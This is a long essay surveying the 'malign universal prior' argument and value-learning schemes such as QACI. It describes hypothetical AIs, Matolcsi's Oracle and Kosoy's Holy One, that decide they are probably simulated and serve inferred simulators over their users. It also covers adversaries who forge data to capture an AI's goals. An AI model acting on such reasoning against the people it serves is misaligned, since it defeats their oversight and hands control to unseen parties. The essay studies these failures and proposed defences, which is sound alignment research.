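Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, where the researcher Sam Eisenstat explained the argument in a way that convinced him. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that the predictor using it is inside the universe. People do assume this about themselves, because anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it.

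Adversaries gain weight in the universal prior by copying only the data of decision-makers. Someone who took it for granted that predictors exist inside universes wouldn't give adversaries this extra weight. So part of the prior's confidence in simulations may come from a mistake that adversaries could exploit.

Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for God aimed at someone who believes that minds are separate from matter. That argument says you should be surprised to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being created the universe and takes an interest in you, and you had better do what He wants. Wyeth first thought that Occam's razor would defeat both arguments. He now thinks that the prior would give this kind of argument more weight than we might, because under the prior, being inside a robot is surprising and needs explaining. In *Formalizing Embeddedness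 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely the failures that AIXI is commonly alleged to have when it is part of its own world, and to prove that they occur.

A commenter under Wyeth's post drew the line between an attack and a fair deal differently, according to whether the prior's weights correctly measure how much each universe matters. If they do, adversaries in a simple universe are only offering a trade, and an AI that accepts gets a share of something more important than its own world. If the prior gives simple universes far too much weight, adversaries who know this can persuade the AI to give up its whole universe for a small share of theirs. One reply was that experience should correct the mistake once the promised reward fails to arrive. But by then the AI may have done something irreversible, such as handing over power.

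Correcting the mistake Wyeth identified may not remove the problem. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a predictor that knows it is a physical object in the universe and asks which of the predictors with its data it might be. Alien civilisations could build many such predictors and feed them the same data, then bits of their own choosing. Physical replicas of Earth ("zoos") would work as well as simulations, as in Wei Dai's example. Most of the predictors with this data would then belong to aliens, so a predictor that expected interference would be reasoning correctly.

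### Matolcsi's Oracle

In November 2024 David Matolcsi argued that the argument for the prior's malignity doesn't need the universal prior. His post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a hypothetical Oracle, a superintelligence that always tries to predict honestly. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with an alien civilisation. People ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

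Humanity would win the war by any normal calculation, and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the Oracle reasons that short simulations of an Oracle at a turning point in history take little compute, so there may be millions of them for every real case. Someone running such a simulation would probably want to influence real Oracles, and could do it by showing simulated Oracles a satisfied President only when they recommend what the simulator wants. The Oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, so it predicts that the President will approve of giving in.

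Here is a version with invented numbers. For every real Oracle there are 999 simulated ones. A real President would approve of war with a probability of 0.9 and of giving in with a probability of 0.2, while the simulators always show approval for giving in and never for war. The Oracle's honest answers are

war: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

giving in: 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.9992

Matolcsi thinks the people's biggest mistake was asking for a probability. A real decision about the border affects a large part of the universe, while a simulated one affects only whatever the simulators have set aside for it. If we count approval in the real world as a million times more important than approval in a simulation, war beats giving in by 900 to about 201, even though the Oracle still calculates that it is probably in a simulation.

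He applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance he is in a short simulation of someone writing about simulations, and that a thank-you message will appear in the sky when he finishes. But he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation were about to end. He makes his bets and other decisions almost entirely as if he were in the real world.

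Some readers thought the Oracle was simply defective, since it predicts well in simulated worlds and terribly in the only world its users care about. Matolcsi answers that it makes no elementary error, because most Oracles with its evidence are in simulations and it reports what it expects to observe. Others argued that nobody can know what simulators want, so every action is as likely to please them as to annoy them. He replies that all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out the distribution of simulators' values and serves it. That is a decent reply, but it assumes that an AI can learn something about the distribution, and several commenters doubted that any amount of computing power would be enough.

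An infinite universe contains infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the Oracle can't just count them and needs a way to weight them. The universal prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and to moments that are easier to specify within a universe. Matolcsi finds the weighting of moments "very wacky". A friend of his who accepts it once said that making the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited humanity's souls, because moments near such a conspicuous event are easier to describe.

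Matolcsi's simulators win by running many copies, while Christiano's may win with a single copy in a place that is easy to describe. Matolcsi considers the arguments otherwise the same. He thinks questions such as whether life can arise in a very simple machine are basically irrelevant, because the simulators could always live in a universe like ours and run more copies.

This last step doesn't work for a scheme that uses the universal prior, because all the programs that describe one universe share a fixed total weight, however many copies its inhabitants run. The adversaries still need a universe or a pointer with a short description. Matolcsi's version is easier to follow and covers predictors that don't use the universal prior, but it relies on the kind of counting that Christiano called a learning failure. Objections about description lengths remain important for a sum over programs,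 though they may not matter for the Oracle.

His remedy is also hard to transfer. A value-learning scheme with scores between 0 and 1 can't give extra influence to programs whose worlds have more at stake. If the designers removed the cap, a hostile program could describe a world with arbitrarily large stakes, as in Pascal's mugging. They could instead write a separate rule for weighing each world's importance, but *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that the rule would have to be right before the AI had learned anything. If the rule overrated some region of space, aliens could give their zoo planets access to that region. Christiano was pessimistic about finding such a rule.

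### The Holy One and the milkmaid

In Matolcsi's story, a poor farmer whose planet the treaty gives to the aliens asks why anyone who wanted to influence an Oracle would bother to simulate his life in such detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. The farmer has good reason to think he is real, even though the Oracle has good reason to think he isn't.

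Vanessa Kosoy's diagnosis also centers on this disagreement. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* attributes the problem partly to the prior's "unintuitive notion" of simplicity, which ignores running time. Xu shows how a strange measure can lead to strange results by inventing a version of Python in which every letter has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to call a built-in function that runs ordinary Python. If ordinary Python lacks a security feature that the new language was supposed to provide, nearly all the shortest programs lack it too. Similarly, the shortest program that makes a prediction may do so by simulating another universe, whose inhabitants can tamper with the prediction.

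Kosoy thinks this makes the problem look too much like a peculiarity of one prior. In her story, seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being called the Holy One to repair their damaged cosmos. The spell gives her a strong desire to help whoever summoned her. She soon understands the physics of their world, and the idea that she is in a simulation doesn't explain any of it especially well. But she can't explain why she is the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a lump of water in the sea.

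To answer this, she works out what kinds of universe have simple laws and what their civilisations tend to want, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. She finds that many civilisations would have reason to simulate this world from the Holy One's point of view, and that they would put the simulation at a place in their own universe that is very easy to describe. That explains why she is the Holy One. She concludes that the simulators are her true summoners and sets about fulfilling whatever wishes they have for the wizards' world.

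A milkmaid who reasoned equally well would reach a different conclusion. Nobody would gain much by influencing her, so few simulators would simulate her experiences. Suppose that, for each real world, there are 999 simulations that contain only the Holy One's experiences. The Holy One should then be 99.9% sure that she is in a simulation, while these simulations give the milkmaid no reason to doubt that she is real. Neither has made a mistake. But if the Holy One is an AI and the milkmaid is the person it is supposed to serve, they disagree about which world they are in, and further reasoning will not resolve the disagreement.

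A commenter asked whether Kosoy would side with the adversaries if she thought about metacosmology for long enough. She replied, in part, that people and their AI can both be targets and still come to believe in different simulators. She suspects that agents who start from a description of the physical world (the approach behind PreDCA) would agree with one another, but she hasn't proved it. The commenter also found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. Kosoy replied that metacosmology might one day explain the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, and it would then be much harder to dismiss.

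Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, had expected the universal prior to be fairly harmless because he thought the complicated worlds worth targeting would far outnumber the simple worlds able to target them. After making some rough estimates, he changed his mind and put about 85% probability on the prior being malign.

In Steiner's comparison, a program that follows ordinary physics has to pick you out from everyone like you in the universe, while the adversaries' program has to pick you out only from those who use the universal prior. If a fraction f of the people like you use it, the adversaries save about log2(1/f) bits. If everyone uses it, the adversaries save nothing, and he thinks you are probably safe. If one person in a million uses it, they save about 20 bits. The person in the worst position is the first in the universe to find a device that computes the prior, who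 immediately uses it for a momentous decision.

Steiner still considers the result mostly a curiosity, because nobody has such a device. But a value-learning scheme that used the exact prior to define an AI's goals once, for the whole future, would closely resemble his worst case. His estimates are reassuring there only to the extent that the AI would always have to approximate the sum.

### Refusing to go along

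Some people think the answer lies in decision theory. Adversaries spend resources on simulations because they expect to gain something, so an AI that predictably ignores them gives them no reason to try. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, says that anyone who studies metacosmology would need to commit in advance not to accept blackmail from potential simulators. (An AI with this policy would also be immune to Nelson's plan for deterring a rogue AI.)

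The AI has to refuse very reliably, because simulations take few resources to run. If adversaries gain 1,000 times the resources a simulation uses whenever the AI gives way, it must give way in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to deter them. They also have to be able to predict that it will refuse. If they can't tell an AI that refuses from one that gives way, they may simulate both, and the one that refuses will still have reason to think it is in a simulation.

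A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* defended the policy by arguing that the probability that someone is simulating you to influence you depends on how you would respond. If you would ignore them, nobody has that motive, and the probability is zero. On this view, the malign prior is a problem only for agents with a bad decision theory.

Another commenter objected that "you need beliefs in order to choose actions". Decision theories usually start from a description of the situation. The agent has to get that description from its prior, where hostile hypotheses aren't marked as hostile. Suppose an AI's model of the world predicts that almost every available action would reduce utility by ten billion units, and that one action would not. The prediction might reflect a threat from simulators or a real catastrophe. If the AI ignores all such predictions,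 it will also ignore real catastrophes. To ignore only those that come from adversaries, it must use the same model to identify them.

Refusal can still work where the AI has recognised a threat and already knows its own goals. The AI might also adopt a policy of assuming that it isn't in a simulation and never checking. Adversaries who foresaw this would have no reason to simulate the AI, so the policy could make the assumption more likely to be true. But the designers would have to define what counts as a simulation before they could tell the AI to disregard the possibility of being in one. Kosoy has considered an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses, and warns that it might be very difficult to build.

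Forged data pose a different problem, because nobody makes a threat. In the month-of-typing example, the adversaries copy the record and add "b", so the AI predicts that the typist will answer "b". To refuse, the AI would have to replace its best prediction with what the real typist would have said, which is what it was trying to find out.

### A reasonable belief and a captured goal

A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* accepts that believing you might be in a simulation can be entirely rational. If aliens have made many copies of you that will see something strange in the next hour, you should take seriously the possibility that you are one of them. But if the person on Earth can affect far more than the copies can, you should still act as that person would. Caring about the right consequences is enough to produce this behaviour without a special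 rule about simulations.

But the commenter adds that this only moves the problem, because somebody has to give the AI the right utility function. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches a person and infers what the person wants. If aliens can corrupt the AI's predictions about that person, they can corrupt the goals it infers.

Two AIs with the same beliefs can therefore act in opposite ways. Suppose both give a 1% probability to the real typist's world and 99% to the adversaries' simulation. For the people in the real world, action a is good, with a value of 0.9, and action b is bad, with a value of 0.1.

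The first AI already has the goal of helping those people, and nothing it does inside a simulation affects them. For this AI, a is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and b is worth 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. It chooses a, although it is almost certain that it is in a simulation, where its choice will make no difference.

The second AI takes its goals from whoever typed the record. The real typist scores the actions at 0.9 and 0.1, and the adversaries' copy scores them at 0 and 1. The values are now

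V(a) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009

V(b) = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.991

The second AI chooses b. Both AIs use their probabilities to work out what their actions will do, but the second also uses them to decide what to want.

Adversaries can tamper only with the typist in their simulation, but this can still affect the values of an AI in the real world. A sum over programs includes both the real typist and the simulated one wherever someone calculates it, so the real AI and the simulated AI get the same result. The real AI would end up with the real typist's values if it could only take instructions from the people physically next to it.

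The sum also contains no step at which anyone could refuse. Even if the real typist would never give in to blackmail, this affects only the scores in the programs that contain the real typist. The designers can refuse on everyone's behalf by choosing a different definition before they switch the AI on. Once the definition is fixed, adversaries who examine the scheme can see that it will count any program that reproduces the record, which gives them a strong reason to produce one. An AI that understood all of this would still rank b first, because the sum defines its goals.

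## Does the argument hold for predictors that can be computed?

No computer can calculate the sum that would define this AI's goals, because the universal prior is uncomputable. The adversaries run inside programs, so they can't calculate it either. That may defeat their plan, or they may only have to work with rough estimates.

### Why nobody can calculate the prior

To find the total weight of the programs that print the month's typing, you would have to know which programs ever finish printing it. A program that has been running for a year might print the last keystroke tomorrow or never, and Turing proved that no algorithm can tell in every case. You can only run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it finishes. The total rises toward the true weight, but you never know how much is still missing.

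Predictions are harder to approximate than weights, because a prediction is one of these totals divided by another. Suppose the programs found so far that continue the record with "a" together weigh 2^-660, and those that continue it with "b" together weigh 2^-665, so the estimate for "a" is 97%. If a 650-bit program that is still running then prints the record followed by "b", the estimate for "a" drops to 0.1%. Sterkenburg gives a proof that no algorithm can approach these predictions steadily from below. The estimates eventually converge to the right value, but a later one can be worse than an earlier one.

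Anyone who uses the estimates has to stop computing them at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary algorithm. As Sterkenburg points out, it then loses the guarantee that made the universal prior attractive, which is that it will eventually learn any computable pattern.

The proof goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any algorithm that gives a probability for the next bit, a second program can run the algorithm at each step and output whichever bit got the lower probability (or either bit, if the two are equal). The resulting sequence is computable, and the algorithm never gives the true next bit a probability above one half. The second program needn't be much longer than the algorithm, since it adds only a few instructions.

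The same trick shows that no civilisation inside a program can calculate the universal prior exactly, however large its computers are. If one could, it could always write the bit to which the prior gives the lower probability. But the civilisation's program has a fixed length, so the prior's predictions would have to converge on its output, and they never would if every bit were the less likely one.

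### Agents who can't calculate what they are manipulating

Christiano's agents look through other universes for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions. The blogger nostalgebraist asked in 2024 what kind of universes these could be. If the people use the exact prior, their universe does something no Turing machine can do, so agents inside a program can't simulate it. The agents' behaviour still affects the exact prior, but they can't calculate what effect they would like to have. If the people's universe is computable, they must be using some substitute for the prior. The agents can study a substitute, but it isn't clear that they can influence it, because anyone designing a predictor for practical use would probably favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to simulate galaxies before life appears is extremely slow.

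Suppose the substitute does run the agents' own program. When the agents simulate the people using it, their simulation contains a predictor, which contains the agents running the same simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, because most of the computation goes into simulating irrelevant stars and running other programs. If each level gets a thousandth of the steps of the one above, a copy two levels down runs a million times more slowly. By the time the agents see the predictor read their message, that reading is in their own distant past and they can no longer change the message.

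The agents might avoid this by reasoning ahead of the simulation. The objection allows for such reasoning, including guesses about where a predictor will read next based on where it has read before. Deciding what they want the predictor to read would be much harder, because it could require forecasting the far future of another world.

Proponents of the malign prior argument usually treat the agents' approximation as nearly exact and ignore the error. But an approximation at one level may contain a coarser one at the next, and nobody knows whether the errors stay small. nostalgebraist compares this with the flow of air over a wing. Air has almost no friction, but the little it has slows a thin layer of air at the wing's surface, and a theory that leaves out this layer gets the large-scale forces wrong. The comparison doesn't prove that the malign prior argument fails in the same way, and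 nostalgebraist admitted to having no idea how the series of approximations would behave.

### Steering a predictor without running it

A commenter replied that people often influence decisions they couldn't reproduce. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess which signals the officials trust and where the other nine are weak, without reproducing the government or the other experts. Another commenter objected that all ten can do this, so most of them must fail, which is true, but one of them still influences the decision.

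To predict its opponent perfectly, a chess program, for example, would have to model the opponent's model of the program, and so on. Some programs instead judge a position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. They treat all the deeper reasoning as noise and still choose quite good moves.

You can sometimes influence people while knowing almost nothing about them. Suppose a universe has a centre, and its inhabitants fly there and leave a plaque. Anyone elsewhere who simulates that universe and looks at its centre will read the plaque, even though the inhabitants know nothing about the reader's methods.

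So steering a process can take far less computation than running it. It is less clear whether the universal prior is such a process. Some participants tried to settle the question with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. One critic argued that any message sent this way might be pure noise, because agents who defy the oracle's forecast force it to answer at random, and agents who follow the forecast may make many different forecasts come true. The reply was that a forecast can still carry information. If 2^100 messages are possible and only two are consistent with the agents' reactions, 99 of the 100 bits are already determined. Both sides wanted a proper mathematical model but didn't have one.

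The nesting is much less of an obstacle for an adversary targeting a value-learning scheme. To forge a month of typing, the agents have to simulate the Earth only until the end of that month, before the designers have used their predictor. The agents can learn from the designers' notes how the record will be used. They also don't need a detailed forecast to know that they would like a powerful AI to have their values. The slowdown is a stronger objection when people consult a predictor continually and its earlier predictions affect the later data.

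### How much computing power the attack needs

Suppose a predictor runs every program of N bits for T steps. It needs roughly 2^N × T steps in total, and the agents inside any one program get at most T. If N is 650, they have about 2^-650 of the predictor's computing power, so they can't repeat its calculation. But much of that calculation goes into programs that print nothing relevant. The agents need a method that can find the record and judge how to alter it within their own T steps.

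The commenter who gave the example of the ten experts agreed that a malign program has to use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that runs it. If the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power, no program inside it could predict better with the same amount, so the agents would have no opportunity to influence its predictions. A brute-force search through programs uses computing power about as inefficiently as a predictor can.

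T must also be large enough for a universe to form, for life to evolve in it and for its inhabitants to simulate the Earth. If the predictor stops the hostile program before it finishes the record, the program contributes nothing. The attack on a brute-force predictor therefore works only if the users have far more computing power than humans have ever built and the adversaries are far more efficient than the users' method. An AI that estimates the prior by reasoning about it doesn't have to run the hostile programs, so it could fall for the attack with much less computing power.

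### Induction with a limit on length and time

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, works out what remains of the usual guarantees when a predictor has limited time and memory. The predictor runs every N-bit string as a program for at most T steps and gives each string the same weight, 2^-N. Short programs still get more weight because they can be padded to N bits in more ways. If N is 1,000, a 650-bit program appears 2^350 times, for a total weight of 2^-650.

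The programs give probabilities instead of definite bits, so a program that predicts badly loses weight but stays on the list. A program that printed bits would drop out at its first mistake, and a finite list of such programs could run out.

The predictor's error on an observation is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Bushnaq proves that the predictor's total expected error exceeds that of any k-bit program on its list by at most k bits. If a 1,000-bit program forecasts a million observations well, the predictor's expected error is at most a thousandth of a bit per observation higher on average. The bound holds even if the process that produced the data isn't on the list, and even if the data change character halfway through. If we switch to another reference machine, the bound grows by the length of an interpreter, and the time limit has to rise from T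 to roughly T × log2(T).

But the guarantee limits only the total error, so it still allows the single mistake an adversary needs. Suppose the intended program has 650 bits, a hostile program has 630, and no others matter. Both print the month's typing. The predictor accumulates about 630 bits of error on the typing, because the hostile program's weight is 2^-630. When the typist answers "a", the predictor has given that answer a probability of about 2^-20, which adds another 20 bits. The total is 650 bits, exactly the penalty that the guarantee allows for a 650-bit program that makes no mistakes. The predictor therefore satisfies the guarantee even though it got the one important answer wrong with 99.9999% confidence.

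Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether the argument holds for predictors that can be computed. One preferred induction with limits because it is computable and its total error is bounded. Another replied that a hostile program can keep its error well below the bound and still choose when to make false predictions, or make them only about actions that nobody is likely to take. This commenter offered perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of why the bound would rule this out.

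The time limit may do more to stop the attack than the error bound. A commenter there noted that such limits usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. They would also exclude most universes in which adversaries could evolve. The remaining programs would predict by shortcuts, perhaps with a statistical model of how people type.

A time-limited predictor that models the keystrokes without simulating the typist might be good enough for plain prediction. But a value-learning scheme also needs a person who could spend years reflecting on a question, and a model that predicts typing well may not contain one. If the time limit removes every program that contains the typist, the intended observers have no weight, the dominance condition can't hold, and the remaining programs determine the AI's goals.

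Hostile programs might also survive as learning algorithms. The same commenter suspected that a brute-force search would eventually find a program that is itself an efficient learning algorithm and might have goals of its own. The defender of limits doubted this, because a learning algorithm that has to discover a model is almost never the shortest way to write that model down. The critic replied that many learning algorithms are shorter than a description of a moderately complex world. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where the hostile goals come from. Christiano's agents get theirs from evolution without making the program longer, and a fast program that skips evolution might have to specify them explicitly.

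### What counts as an approximation?

Proponents often call the universal prior an ideal that real systems can approximate. Sterkenburg argues that we learn almost nothing about a system by calling it an approximation to the prior, because every computable prediction method is one for some choice of machine and limits. For any such method, you can design a universal machine that runs no other predictor within the limits. We therefore can't conclude from that label alone that a system is vulnerable or that it predicts well. Both depend on which hypotheses the system favours and how it searches them.

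Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth set out in 2023. Defenders of the prior answer the objection that it depends on an arbitrary reference machine by saying that the predictions of any two machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can calculate the prior by saying that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both answers. Convergence requires that neither prior rule out anything the other allows, but by Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and may then disagree forever about the same data.

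Long-run convergence never much helped a scheme that sets an AI's goals from a single answer, but Neth's dilemma removes a common excuse for treating the choice of machine as a minor detail.

One reply is that the exact prior represents what you believe, and an approximation is only a tool for working it out. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold uncomputable beliefs. But the AI in a value-learning scheme doesn't have to hold them. Its designers can define the goal using the exact sum and leave the AI to estimate it, just as a mathematician can define a number without being able to calculate it. The sum then again includes the hostile programs that no computer could run.

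### Does the problem reach practical systems?

Nobody has shown the effect in an experiment. Christiano's 2016 post was about an idealised prior, and he treated the danger as remote from practical systems. One respondent argued that he had underestimated it, because any realistic AI has to predict an environment far too complex to simulate and so must reason about it in general terms. The AI could conclude from that reasoning that it is in a simulation, whether or not anyone gave it a universal prior. In the exchange that followed, both sides agreed that the problem was a weak point in current theory, and that something like the universal prior still played a part in every credible proposal for recovering a person's utility function.

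A commenter on nostalgebraist's question took the opposite view, arguing that the attack works on an AI that uses a separate component to determine which universe it is in and accepts the answer without further thought. Systems built by training large neural networks probably won't have such a component, and a capable AI could notice that a hypothesis contains manipulators and discount it, as people do. Discounting such hypotheses, like refusing blackmail, mainly helps an AI that already knows its goals.

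Neural networks have a related problem that doesn't involve other universes. Christiano says in *Better priors as a safety problem* that training a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, so the network needs more data and generalises in ways people wouldn't endorse. He considers this an alignment problem. A badly chosen prior can mislead a system even without the adversaries in the malign prior argument.

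In the discussion of the 2024 objection, nostalgebraist pointed out that if everyone lives in a computable universe, the manipulators are also trying to work out where they are, and others could deceive them in the same way. A civilisation that expects others to reason as it does might therefore leave the prior alone, and then everyone could trust it. The other participant thought this could happen, but that there might also be whole worlds of powerful, naive agents worth deceiving.

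If the exact sum defines an AI's goals, even an AI that isn't naive has to estimate that sum with the same kind of argument people have used, and it might remain unsure. Suppose the typist scores actions a and b at 0.9 and 0.1, while the adversaries' copy scores them at 0 and 1. The AI thinks either the hostile programs or the intended ones hold 99% of the weight, but doesn't know which. It will choose b if it gives the hostile case a probability above about 44%. At 30%, a is worth about 0.63 and b about 0.37, so it chooses a.

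## How do schemes that point at a person keep that person in the majority?

The AI's guess about who holds the weight would matter less if the definition of its goals clearly favoured the real person. Designers have some control over this, because they choose which data identify the person and how a program must match those data. Christiano identified a person by data about the brain. Tamsin Leake used a large random file on a computer, and Vanessa Kosoy used the person's role in bringing the AI into existence.

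### A brain with an unlimited computer

Indirect normativity, philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means giving an AI a procedure for working out its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano's 2012 version combines a mathematical model of one human brain with an imaginary computer that has unlimited speed and memory. The simulated person thinks for as long as necessary and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the AI tries to maximize.

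The person would probably start by building a pleasant place to live and simulating some colleagues. They could then simulate worlds like ours, watch what the AI does in them, and base the number on whether they approve. The AI only needs sensible beliefs about the result and never has to run any of this, just as we can be fairly sure that such a person would disapprove of torture without simulating them. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

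The definition finds its brain model by searching for one that explains recordings of the person's brain. A program whose inhabitants simulate the person can explain the recordings too. As with the month of typing, better data don't rule out such programs.

Wei Dai worried that the AI could influence the answer. If the simulated person reasons about the AI, the AI's choices affect what the person concludes, so the AI might act in whatever way leads the person to return an easily satisfied goal. Another commenter replied that the AI has no such influence if the simulation takes no input from it and never runs a copy of it. But the person eventually has to consider the AI, because the number is supposed to depend on what the AI does. Someone with unlimited computing power may also be tempted to search all programs for a useful one, which would mean running the hostile programs too.

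Wei Dai also doubted that the AI would understand the definition. Suppose the designers replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a string that is easy to compute from the recordings but practically impossible to reverse. The definition then recovers the recordings by brute force, so the goal is mathematically the same. We can still tell that it rules out torture, but an AI that has only the formula can't. Christiano answered that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask. Wei Dai wondered what it would ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally.

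An AI in this position would be very easy to sway. Say the intended programs hold 99.9% of the weight, but the AI has no idea how they score actions a and b and expects 0.5 for each. Adversaries hold the other 0.1%, and the AI can predict that they give a 0 and b 1. Then

V(a) = 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.4995

V(b) = 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005

and the AI picks b. As far as it can tell, the intended observers' margin is zero, so they can't satisfy the dominance condition with any amount of weight.

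*The formal goal is a pointer* responds to worries of this kind by arguing that a self-improving AI will eventually model human values very well anyway, as part of modeling the world. This is probably true of any AI powerful enough to matter, but the AI would have to reach that point before it did anything irreversible.

Wei Dai raises a further objection that applies even without an adversary. If human values are partly selfish, the people in the simulation may direct the AI to serve themselves rather than the people outside. A model can match the brain recordings perfectly and still have different interests from the person it copies.

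Christiano later moved away from hypothetical people with unlimited computers. In his revised version, the AI predicts how people living in the real world under its protection would judge their own futures. He wanted these people to be indistinguishable from real ones, so that none could tell from their surroundings that they were helping to define a goal. Wei Dai asked whether the AI could predict them well if they lived in very improbable futures.

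### A random file as a landmark

Leake's scheme, from 2023, doesn't look for a brain at all. It looks for a file. The name QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and Leake introduces it through a conversation among characters from an anime series. The people who build the AI follow three steps:

1. They generate several gigabytes of random data, called the blob, and read it immediately.
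2. If it looks random, they carry on. If it turned out to contain a question, they would work on the question for about a week and store a signed answer.
3. They launch an AI whose goal depends on the answer they would have stored if the blob had been a particular question.

In reality the blob is random, so nobody has to do the week of work. The first hypothetical question asks for a good way of scoring actions from 0 to 1. A week is short for that, so the person can answer with a formula in which they receive a further question, with notes attached, and have another week to work on it. They can continue the work over as many weeks as it takes, and run many weeks in parallel in case one goes wrong. All of these weeks are set before the AI's launch, so the AI can't deceive or pressure the person.

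*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, which describes the approach of Leake's organisation, argues that data causally linked to a human are an easier target than a physical concept. To maximise diamonds, for example, an AI would need a definition of "diamond" that still worked after its understanding of physics changed.

The definition must find the blob without knowing the laws of physics in advance. For this, Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, use pairs of programs. A decoder takes the complete state of a simulated world and splits it into the blob and everything else. An encoder puts the world back together with a different string in the blob's place. The pair has to work for every string of the blob's length, so it acts as a pointer that can write as well as read. Each pair gets a weight of roughly

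simplicity × closeness in time × similarity of pasts / running time

The third factor gives more weight to pairs for which the world containing the question has the same past as the world containing the random file. An early note on the scheme, *QACI*, suggests that if the random file came from a quantum measurement, inserting a question might just mean finding the branch of the universe where the measurement came out differently.

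One definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson offer gives an L-bit program that finishes after n steps a weight of

1 / (2^L × (n + 1))^2

Each extra bit therefore divides the weight by four, where the universal prior divides it by two. This makes filler harmless, because the 2^k versions of a program padded with k useless bits each have 4^-k of its weight, or 2^-k in total. But the steeper penalty also gives shorter programs a larger advantage. An adversarial program 20 bits shorter than the intended one has 2^40 times its weight instead of 2^20.

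The blob has to be random because a decoder could otherwise produce it from memory that doesn't store it. The decoder could read an empty stretch of memory and flip whichever bits turn that stretch into the blob. It would still pass the test of working for every string, since the encoder can flip the same bits back. But if the blob is random, the list of flips takes as many bits as the blob itself, so this decoder has almost no weight. A program that finds a place where somebody has stored the blob has far more weight.

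### Noise and forgery

*QACI* distinguishes two kinds of mislocation. In a naive mislocation, a program finds the blob somewhere nobody intended, and inserting a question there produces garbage. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent has arranged its surroundings to attract as much weight as possible. Leake hopes the naive kind will do little harm, because the AI averages over all the scoring functions it finds and the noise should mostly cancel.

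In an example with invented numbers, the intended scoring functions have 10% of the weight and prefer the right action to every other by 0.5, which gives it a lead of 0.05. The other 90% is split equally among 10,000 unrelated functions that score every action at random. Their combined scores for any two actions typically differ by about 0.004, too little to overcome that lead. But the AI chooses among every string it could output, and if there are 2^1000 of them, the one with the highest random score gains roughly 0.1, so the AI picks it instead. With a million unrelated functions, that gain falls to about 0.01 and the AI picks the right action again.

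Averaging does nothing against copies made by a single adversary, because they all return the same scores. The intended observers then need enough weight to meet the dominance condition.

For each place where the question might be, Leake and Persson rescale the answers so that their weights add up to one. This keeps a world from counting for less merely because the answer was hard to find, but it also makes forged answers more dangerous, since a forgery has to outweigh only the real answers to the same question. If the person never produced a valid answer, a forgery with almost no weight would receive all the weight that belonged to that place. Setting up many weeks side by side guards against a single failure, provided that the first week goes well enough for the person to set them up.

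### What a forger can get past

Designers can't keep the blob secret from a serious adversary, because the AI's goal contains an exact copy of it, and anyone who simulates the Earth or inherits its archives can read it. So each of QACI's defences has to work against a forger who knows the blob.

The first defence is to use only the earliest matching moment after the starting point for each decoder. If an AI on Earth later fills its surroundings with fake answers, a decoder that can read both a fake and the real answer will pick the real one, because the person stored it within a week.

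The forger can respond with a new format, such as a pattern of grooves on the largest object it controls. A decoder for that format can't read the person's laptop, so the first match it finds is the forgery. Weight falls with the square of the number of elapsed steps, so a forgery that appears after 100 times as many steps has its weight divided by 10,000. But a decoder that is seven bits shorter makes up for this, because 4^7 is 16,384. In a universe of the adversary's own, the rule offers no protection, because the copy is the earliest match there.

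*QACI* considers a stricter cut-off, accepting only questions and answers that precede the first instance of the AI. This would exclude anything the AI writes after its launch, however many fakes it makes. But an adversary elsewhere could write the fake answer first and start its copy of the AI afterwards. The later formalisation omits this cut-off, and Leake and Persson say it isn't clear that tying the search more closely to the AI would help much with the failures that concern them.

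The signature is a hash of the answer and the question together, 2^31 bits long, or about 270 megabytes. It has no secret key, so it doesn't prove who wrote the answer. It is meant to make the answer hard to find by accident or to invent. A plain-text answer might be short enough for a decoder to create it from empty memory by flipping bits. Adding a hash makes the text much longer, but length alone gives no protection, because a short program can compute a hash. Leake and Persson therefore require a hash that takes longer to compute than a proper decoder can run.

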